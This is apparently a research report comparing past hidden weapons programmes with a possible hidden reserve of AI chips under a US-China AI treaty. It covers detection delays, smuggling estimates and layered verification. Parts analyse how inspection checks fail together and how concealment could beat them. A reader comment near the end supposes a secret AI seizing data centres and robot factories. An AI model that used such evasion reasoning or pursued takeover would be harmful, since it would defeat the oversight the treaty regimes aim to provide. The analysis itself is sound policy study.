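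Libya's admissions allowed a rare check on earlier intelligence. In its *Case Study: Libya*, the WMD Commission found that American agencies had been fairly accurate about what nuclear equipment Libya had bought, but had overestimated Libya's ability to use it. They had said that Libya could make enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, but inspections showed that this was unrealistic. They had also estimated that Libya had made up to 100 tonnes of mustard gas, but Libya declared about 24.

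### Fifteen cases compared

In the table, the start is the year a state began work on the programme or plant. For a store, it is the year of the false declaration or, if there was none, the earliest year the material is known to have been there. The year of first suspicion is when outsiders first had specific evidence, even if they ignored it. The year of confirmation is when at least one foreign government or inspectorate could treat the hidden item as established. The last column gives what first led outsiders to the hidden item, which was often not what proved it existed. Asterisks mark contested dates.

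| Case | Start | First suspicion | Confirmed | Delay in years | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona reactor* | 1958 | 1958 | 1960 | 3 | Human sources |
| Soviet Union: Biopreparat | 1973 | 1979 | 1989 | 16 | Human source (defector) |
| South Africa: nuclear weapons* | 1977 | 1977 | 1993 | 16 | Voluntary disclosure |
| Iraq: calutrons | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 | Human source (defector) |
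| Iraq: germ weapons | 1985 | 1991 | 1995 | 10 | Purchases and accounting |
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 1992 | 3 | Inspection (samples) |
| Libya: centrifuges* | 1995 | 2000 | 2003 | 8 | Purchases (spies in the supply network) |
| Iran: centrifuge tests at Kalaye* | 1998 | 2002 | 2003 | 5 | Human sources (exiles) |
| Libya: mustard shells | 2004 | 2011 | 2011 | 7 | Fall of the government |
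| Iran: Fordow enrichment plant* | 2007 | By 2009 | 2009 | 2 | Intelligence agencies, method unpublished |
| Syria: uranium for its reactor* | 2007 | 2008 | 2026 | 19 | Fall of the government |
| North Korea: first Yongbyon enrichment plant* | 2009 | 2009 | 2010 | Under 2 | Voluntary disclosure |
| Iran: store at Turquzabad | 2009 | 2018 | 2019 | 10 | Intelligence agency, method unpublished |
| Syria: chemical munitions* | 2013 | 2014 | 2026 | 13 | Fall of the government |
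| North Korea: second Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Under 2 | Imagery |

Several of these delays could reasonably be longer or shorter:

- Dimona's would be five years if the count began with Ben-Gurion's decision in 1955.
- South Africa's would be close to zero if the 1977 test site counted as proof.
- Libya's centrifuge work would have taken over 20 years to confirm if the count began in the early 1980s, or five if American knowledge of Khan's shipments in 2000 were enough.
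- Syria's munitions would drop from 13 years to about four if the sarin attack of 2017 counted as confirmation.
- Syria's uranium may have been in the country before 2007, the year Israel bombed the reactor.
- Fordow, Kalaye and the first Yongbyon plant all probably followed earlier work that outsiders cannot date well.

North Korea's Kangson site is missing because nobody outside the country knows when the plant began enriching uranium. Changing any one of the contested dates moves the 15-case average by about a year at most.

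On average, the four stores took about 12 years to confirm, and the 11 programmes and plants took about seven. This fits the physical reasons to expect that stores are harder to find, but four cases are too few to measure the difference well. In five cases, outsiders had specific suspicions at least four years before they could confirm them.

The first lead came from people with inside knowledge in four cases and from a change of government in three. Inspectors made the first discovery in only two, when they tested North Korea's plutonium and when they added up Iraq's growth medium. They were more often useful after the first discovery. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of nuclear verification, says that the IAEA's main task in Iraq, South Africa and Libya was to verify that the weapons programme was gone.

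### How accurate were intelligence estimates?

Some researchers have compared larger samples of old intelligence estimates with what historians now know. Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, did this for American, British, West German and East German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a summary for Good Authority, he reports that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while the West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. From the 1960s on, agencies underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. They did worse on large programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports, and better where IAEA inspections were stricter.

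*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that was apparently an early version of a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, found nearly the reverse. It examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or judged it correctly, mainly for policy-related reasons.

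The two results conflict partly because their samples differ. The conference paper covers only American intelligence on states thought to have sought a bomb. Bollfrass scored individual estimates by several countries' agencies, so a correct judgment that an agency repeated for years could count many times. The disagreement about which error is more common is harder to explain, but it may depend on how each study decided that an estimate was wrong.

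Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, studied 199 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries intended to get nuclear weapons. He left out 54 more because words such as "might" made them impossible to score. The figures in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* imply that 49 per cent of the judgments made in 1957 and 1958 were correct, and 87 per cent of those made from 1960 onwards. Many early errors were false alarms about friendly countries such as West Germany, Japan and Canada. New American spy satellites probably did not cause the improvement, because they concentrated on other countries.

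His data also show that when the analysts gave something no chance of happening, it happened anyway in three of 36 cases.

None of these accuracy figures is a detection rate, because an agency can be right about most countries and still miss every secret programme. If five of 100 countries are secretly building a bomb and the agency reports that none of the 100 is, it is right about 95 per cent of them.

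Narang's research comes closer to measuring concealment. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) classifies every state that had pursued nuclear weapons by how it did so. Some built a bomb as fast as they could, some kept the option open, some relied on a powerful country's tolerance, and some hid their programmes. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, counts 29 states that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build bombs and ten succeeded. Most of the states that hid their programmes were caught, including Iraq, Libya and Syria.

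Narang counts South Africa as the only successful hider, but that count depends on how he classifies the other states. He places Israel among the states that relied on a powerful country's tolerance, although Israel hid Dimona from the United States while it was most vulnerable. Counting Israel as a hider would raise the number of successes from one to two.

### Why nobody can calculate a clean detection rate

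The table's record of 15 exposures out of 15 says nothing about the detection rate, because undiscovered programmes are missing from it.

Missing cases also distort the average delay. North Korea's newest plant is in the table because outsiders recognised it in under two years. A plant started elsewhere in 2024 and hidden until 2040 could not appear yet, and leaving out such plants makes the average too short. But the table also omits some attempts that outsiders caught early. Sokolski writes that the United States acted on the first signs that Taiwan was seeking a bomb in the 1970s, and almost immediately on evidence about South Korea. Adding such cases would shorten the average, and nobody knows which error is larger.

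The rate would also depend on how much proof counts as detection. Counting every justified suspicion would make South Africa an early success, but it would also include false alarms such as Kumchang-ri. The chance of detection also varies by country. Miller argues in separate research that a civilian nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be discovered, so a rate drawn from countries with nuclear power stations might not apply to one without them.

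A programme can also be found too late to stop it from producing weapons. Iraq had already filled bombs with germ agents when UNSCOM exposed its programme, and South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons before its programme was revealed. But early detection does not guarantee action. For Sokolski's project, historians reconstructed eight cases of nuclear or missile proliferation, and former officials checked their accounts. The project found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason for inaction. American policymakers understood Pakistan's progress well, for example, but had other priorities.

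### What ten successes would prove

Suppose researchers had picked ten independent cases before anyone knew the outcomes, and outsiders had then found all ten. If the true miss rate were 26 per cent, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent. The perfect record would therefore rule out only miss rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to the clean record Baker found for the strongest nuclear inspection systems.

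Real cases are not independent. The Gulf War led to the discovery of Iraq's calutrons and its germ weapons, and Assad's fall exposed two Syrian stores. If the ten cases provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

### How long a project might stay hidden

If a project takes eight years on average to detect, and detection is equally likely at any time, the chance that it is still hidden after *t* years is e^(−*t*/8). The chance of detection is about 12 per cent a year, so about 88 per cent of projects are still hidden after one year, 78 per cent after two and 69 per cent after three.

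Ten of the 15 cases in the table (67 per cent) stayed hidden for more than three years. That is close to the share a constant chance of discovery would predict, but it is not good evidence that the chance is constant, because two more cases were found after about three years and the table includes only programmes that were exposed.

The chance of discovery probably changes over time. A growing project hires more people and buys more equipment, so its risk of exposure should rise. Once a state has finished its weapons and put them into storage, the risk may fall. Some projects are also harder to find than others from the start, and these will tend to be the ones still hidden after a few years.

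These differences matter even if the average delay stays at eight years. The calculations below compare a constant chance of detection with one that rises steadily from zero, and with a mixture in which half the projects take an average of two years to find and the other half take 14. The last column uses 17 years because Jacques Hymans reported in *Foreign Affairs* that successful bomb projects launched after 1970 took about that long on average, compared with about seven for earlier ones.

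| Chance of detection | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 69% | 12% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 90% | 3% |
| Half easy to find, half hard | 52% | 15% |

The average delay alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a short project would stay hidden. The chance of it staying hidden for three years could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Political events can also change the odds suddenly, as Assad's fall did in Syria.

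## How do AI chips compare with what states have hidden before?

AI chips are easier to count than most things states have hidden, because a few companies make nearly all of them and keep sales records. But they are harder to recognise as contraband, because almost every chip has an ordinary commercial use. The nearest real test is the smuggling of American-designed chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled there by the end of 2025.

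### Chips beside uranium, germs and munitions

| Feature | Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium | Germ cultures | Chemical munitions | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | The state's own plants | The state's own laboratories | Mostly the state's own factories | A few companies |
| Sales records | For some of the equipment | For growth medium and equipment | For ingredients and some parts | Invoices and serial numbers, at least to the first buyer |
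| Size | One person could carry a bomb's worth | A vial can restart production | A storeroom can hold dozens | Eight chips fill a server the size of a large suitcase |
| Civilian use | Little | Vaccines and research | None | Nearly all chips |
| Traces in storage | Radiation, within about 100 metres | None if sealed | Residues if they leak | None |
| Shelf life | Decades or longer | Years, or decades for anthrax spores | Decades for mustard, often far less for sarin | Typically three to six years in use |
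| Loss of value | Very slow | Slow | Slow | Fast, as better chips appear |

The small number of producers would help inspectors most. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. UNSCOM had a similar advantage with the Scud missiles that Iraq imported from a single supplier, but not with the missiles Iraq built itself.

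China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly with stockpiled foreign memory chips. But Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need Huawei's records as well as Nvidia's, and only China could give them access to Huawei's.

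Even Nvidia's records don't cover a chip's whole life. The company sells mostly to server makers, which often sell through distributors and resellers. Grunewald and Fist write that American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up. American export law gives them little reason to find out, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

A useful reserve of chips would have to be large. UNSCOM worried about even small gaps in Iraq's accounting for growth medium, but a hundred missing chips would hardly matter to a rival. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 200,000 H100e, which would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers if the chips were all H100s. Inspectors could tolerate small errors in their accounts and still notice a gap of that size, if they started with good records.

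Only chips in use draw much power, so inspectors could not find a stored reserve by looking for electricity use or cooling. Environmental sampling would not help either, because chips over the limit leave the same traces as permitted chips, if they leave any.

Unlike uranium, chips are computers, and Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let an owner prove roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers in known places. A chip in a warehouse could not reply, but if inspectors had its serial number on a list, they would notice the missing reply and could ask where the chip was. The method could not help with chips that were never listed.

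A hidden stock of chips also loses value much faster than a hidden stock of uranium. The uranium that Syria hid for almost 19 years could still have fuelled a reactor. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a reserve with as much computing power as one quarter's world sales would equal only 40 per cent of the current quarter's sales after a year, and 16 per cent after two. A cap on chips would slow this decline, because an old reserve would keep more of its relative value if rivals could not buy newer chips.

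### How accurately can anyone count chips?

Most chip companies do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the company's reported AI hardware revenue between chip models and dividing each part by an estimated price. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, it assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell difference of 460,000 chips amounts to more than a million H100e, at the ratio of about 2.5 H100e per chip implied by Epoch AI's smuggling data.

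Bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice. The correction cut Epoch's world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5 per cent.

A treaty could remove much of this error by requiring Nvidia to show inspectors its shipping records, so that nobody had to estimate shipments from revenue. Determining how many of those chips were in a particular country would still be hard. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that estimates for China are least certain for chips sold worldwide, such as Nvidia's older A100, and better for chips designed only for the Chinese market.

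Inspectors would also have to account for chips that had worn out. If a state said it had scrapped its older chips without inspectors present, that would be as hard to confirm as Iraq's claim about its melted-down munitions.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the rules.

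Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled to China in two ways. It first listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

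The estimate of how much smuggling went unnoticed is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling had come to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote puts the upper limit at 60 per cent.

Epoch AI's second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for chips that buyers obtained elsewhere. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

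Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first, and got an overall median of 660,000. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed total. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, but also that most of the servers went there.

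The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100e. As with UNSCOM's accounting for growth medium, the gap needs explaining but does not show where the chips went. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the 50,000 reached China.

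The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. The company says its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

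Without these two cases, the list would contain only about 30,000 H100e. Epoch AI nevertheless says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That seems slightly too confident, since its first method allows for a total as low as 180,000.

### Do other estimates agree?

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two channels: many small sellers, and a few cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass some of the chips on. Their figure covers one year and counts chips of any model equally, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 660,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips.

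The closeness of the two figures is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI based its second method on the CNAS model and took its 2024 assumptions about sellers from there. An error in those assumptions would affect both estimates. Grunewald and Fist had also changed their own view. In October 2023 they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for the same year is 11 times that number.

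Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they treat goods in transit. Some of the gap may also come from chips that appear in the known cases.

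The purchases that researchers can document individually are far smaller. A September report by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's earlier fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), lists, among other buyers, a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s.

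C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through other Asian countries to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips. C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the documents. The shipments confirm that restricted chips reach China by several channels, but a few hundred chips are too few to help choose between the figures of 290,000 and 1.6 million.

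### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide to a treaty

The smuggling figures do not show how often a state that broke an agreement would succeed in hiding chips. Smugglers had to deceive American exporters and officials, but China had no duty to declare the chips, and Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal there. Some buyers hardly hid them. Costello (2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that many notices openly named Nvidia products. China's customs records may also include smuggled servers, since these did not have to be hidden from Chinese authorities.

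The United States also had few resources for enforcing its export controls. Grunewald and Fist counted six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and put the 2024 enforcement budget for every kind of controlled export at about $55 million. A treaty could provide many more inspectors and a right to enter data centres. It would also oblige China to declare its chips.

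A government hiding chips from a treaty might be harder to detect than grey-market sellers, who advertise because they need customers. Grunewald and Fist found 132 online listings for restricted chips in a partial search. A government building a reserve would not have to advertise, and it could buy chips legally before signing and tell very few people where they were. Researchers would then have no market to study, although suppliers would still have records of the original sales.

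Those books have been investigators' best source so far. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

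UNSCOM similarly used foreign suppliers' records to reconstruct what Iraq had bought years earlier. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose that person's past shipments. But reconstruction takes time. Megaspeed went on the blacklist 17 months after the inspection, and the public record still does not show where the 50,000 chips are.

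## What chance would a hidden reserve of AI chips have?

A state that prepared well could probably keep some chips hidden despite an agreement, but the main published estimate is that they would amount to about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power or less. Nobody can calculate how long such a reserve would stay hidden. If outsiders found it at the average rate at which they found past weapons programmes, it would probably stay hidden for three years but not for ten. The reserve would be of little use while everyone else's computing power kept growing, but much more useful if that growth had stopped.

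### How many chips could a state hide?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree around 2030 to keep AI chips in data centres that each other's inspectors can monitor. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips competently a year before the deal. It estimates that China could have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power hidden when the deal began, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The group sees a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

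The group works out which chips inspectors could find and treats the rest as hidden. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors should be able to find most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Alexander says inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is near the top of the group's range, so it is better read as a bad case than as a best guess.

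Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. But that figure describes where chips are now, and a state could move some of them out in the year before signing.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the total at the end of 2025. Given that total, the group's range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Its median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the chips later. In one branch of the scenario, where China runs a secret AI project, the assumed figure is only about 500,000.

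All these figures depend on the United States carrying out the plan competently. The group also says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

The percentages look small partly because they are shares of the world's chips. ChinaTalk published two independent estimates of China's computing power, both roughly 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million, or 10 per cent. If its share stayed in that range, China would have to hide between a tenth and a seventh of its own computing power to hide 1.4 per cent of the world's.

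Outside estimates of China's total differ by more than that, so analysts could easily overlook such a gap today. Inspectors with good sales records would do better. The National Academies' rule for plutonium is that a state can confidently hide about a fifth of the error in the accounts. If inspectors knew China's total to within 5 per cent, China could safely hide about 1 per cent of its chips, or little more than 0.1 per cent of the world's. It could safely hide enough to reach the top of the group's range only if the accounts were wrong by 50 per cent or more.

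Estimates of smuggling suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 comes to roughly 1.5 to 8 per cent of the world's total. But inspectors could count any of those chips that now run in ordinary data centres.

### Why inspectors might find the reserve

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, gives the optimists' basic reason. Advanced AI needs many physical chips, which outsiders can detect, count and restrict more easily than data or algorithms.

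This is most true of chips in use. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 500,000 of them would draw around 700 megawatts. Chips five times as efficient would still draw 140 megawatts for the same computing power, about 3,000 times the likely consumption of the centrifuge plant that North Korea revealed in 2010. A state could avoid this power use by keeping the chips in storage, but then it could not run anything on them.

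*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three use equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper argues that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

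Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. They expect cheats could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. States could start using the other three layers soon, though nobody knows how effective they would be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

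Most of this equipment would show what known chips are doing, but a sensor in a declared data centre cannot measure a chip in an undeclared warehouse. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They note that few companies make the chips, and that a developer may be able to train one AI system across many scattered sites. Inspectors might have to watch even sites with a few thousand chips. New chips could report their own location, but a state that extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake the report.

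MIRI has since drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to locate existing chips. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they concede that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could weaken the treaty.

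### Why it might stay hidden

One of the same MIRI researchers is less confident about detecting secret AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that it would be harder to detect than past work on weapons of mass destruction, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few of them. Developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to create about half of the new methods behind two leading AI models, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

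Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem. If AI systems learn to do most AI research themselves, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could reveal it. AI systems already do some of this research at the leading AI companies.

A reserve of 500,000 chips is much easier to find than a group of eight, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, but is uncertain whether verification would succeed.

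*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the history of arms control, starting with the 1963 test ban talks. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. That summer they settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which distant instruments could not reliably distinguish from earthquakes. Stored chips pose a similar problem because outsiders cannot identify them from a distance.

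Other sceptics doubt China's intentions. NIPP (2026), an article from the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China would sign an agreement intending to break it, while American companies would mostly obey because US courts would enforce the rules. It compares China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme while signing a ban, but the ban had no inspectors. The case supports the warning about intentions but doesn't show that inspectors would have failed. The AI Futures Project also allows for cheating when it estimates how much China could hide.

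The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems may matter more for whistleblowers. An American engineer who exposes a secret project can expect some protection from the courts, but a Chinese engineer may have to flee the country. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, along with rewards like those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010.

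NIPP also calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This objection is about whether a cap on chips would be useful, so it would apply even if inspectors found every chip.

### How much do extra checks add?

Suppose inspectors have three checks, and each catches half of all violators. If the checks are independent, a violator has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of escaping all three, so together the checks catch 87.5 per cent of violators. If all three checks miss the same violators, they catch only 50 per cent.

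The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose 30 per cent of violators keep secrets so well that every check misses them. Each check would still catch half of all violators if it caught about 71 per cent of the rest.

| How the checks fail | Caught by three checks | Caught by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Together for 30% of violators, otherwise independently | 68% | 70% |
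| Always together | 50% | 50% |

In the middle case, doubling the number of checks adds only two percentage points. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", which is plausible for equipment that works in different ways but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which all depend on somebody who knows the secret. A state that tells only a few loyal people could defeat all three. Sales records held abroad would add more, because they don't depend on loyalty inside the country.

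### How many people could keep the secret?

A one in 1,000 chance that each insider talks in a given year may be too high an estimate for a closed state. Biopreparat's 1,000 or more experts on deadly pathogens worked for about 16 years before one defector convinced Western leaders that the weapons program existed. That is roughly one decisive leak per 16,000 person-years.

The table applies both rates to three imaginary projects over three years, assuming that people decide independently whether to talk.

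| Project | People who know | Exposed, at 1 in 1,000 a year | Exposed, at 1 in 16,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one store | 10 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Chips running in one data centre | 300 | 59% | 5% |
| Chips running in 100 small sites | 2,000 | Over 99% | 31% |

Splitting the chips between small sites would make each site's power use less conspicuous, but more people would know the secret. Automation could reduce the number of people needed.

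The Soviet rate may be too low for China today, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel or speak to foreigners. It is also a rough figure from a single programme, and it counts only leaks that changed governments' minds.

### How long could a reserve stay hidden?

Leaks are only one way to find a reserve. The next table combines all methods into one constant yearly chance of detection. The 12 per cent row is based on the average delay of eight years in the 15 weapons cases. The other rows are illustrations.

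| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 12% | 88% | 69% | 29% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | Under 1% |

If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding the reserve each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for three years. They would almost certainly find it within ten years.

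The 12 per cent figure has only weak historical support, because it comes from programmes that were eventually exposed, none of which involved chips. Sales data give some idea of how accurately inspectors could count chips. No record shows how often the checks would fail together, how well the new monitoring equipment would resist a determined government, or whether AI would help concealers more than inspectors, so any figures for these are guesses.

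The AI Futures Project thinks outsiders would very likely detect a secret project of the size its scenario describes, though it is less sure without new tools such as reliable lie detectors. No such lie detector exists yet, and today's polygraphs are not reliable enough for screening.

A government must also be sure enough of a violation to act on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to co-operate as a violation, which would let governments respond before anyone found the chips. But Iraq's obstruction helped persuade the United States in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, when it had none. A refusal would therefore justify pressure for access better than it would justify an attack.

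### What would the reserve be worth?

In Plan A, the rest of the world continues to add chips. Other projects would use about 100 million H100e for AI research, 200 times the secret project's 500,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden chips would need more than ten years to give China a decisive advantage. At the 12 per cent annual detection rate, outsiders would find them within ten years about 70 per cent of the time.

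The ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast AI methods improve, because better methods let a project do more with the same chips. Suppose rivals achieve some result with 200 times the secret project's computing power and then pause. If better methods halve the computing needed for that result every year, the secret project can match it after about eight years. It takes about five years if the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year, and about 13 years if it falls by one-third a year.

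The AI Futures Project therefore wants progress to come mainly from adding chips instead of from better methods, because a secret project can copy methods but not chips. Its plan would also make companies publish their research. The group hopes this would discourage them from investing in new methods, but accepts that a secret project would see nearly all of those they did find. The plan would also hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s, which would give a secret project time to catch up.

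A reserve could matter more under a full halt. MIRI's draft treaty bans using more than 10^24 computing operations to train an AI system. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the limit in about a month, and 100,000 could exceed it more than 1,000 times over in a year. Companies had already trained models above the limit when MIRI proposed it, so crossing it is not dangerous in itself, but rivals that obeyed the treaty would have stopped there.

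In an online discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a halt. If talks on restarting AI dragged on until 2040, the member wrote, a secret project might by then have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be close to automating AI research. The member did not think the outcome was obvious.

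A reader disagreed, arguing that Plan A would be more vulnerable than a halt because a secret AI could seize some of the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan allows. After a halt, the reader said, the AI would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. The reader also guessed that spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of uncovering a secret project.

The same reader pointed out that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a reserve that needs ten years to produce results would wear out first. The state could make the chips last longer by running only some of them at a time, but that would slow the project. To keep the full number running for a decade, it would have to secretly obtain new chips from factories that inspectors were already watching.
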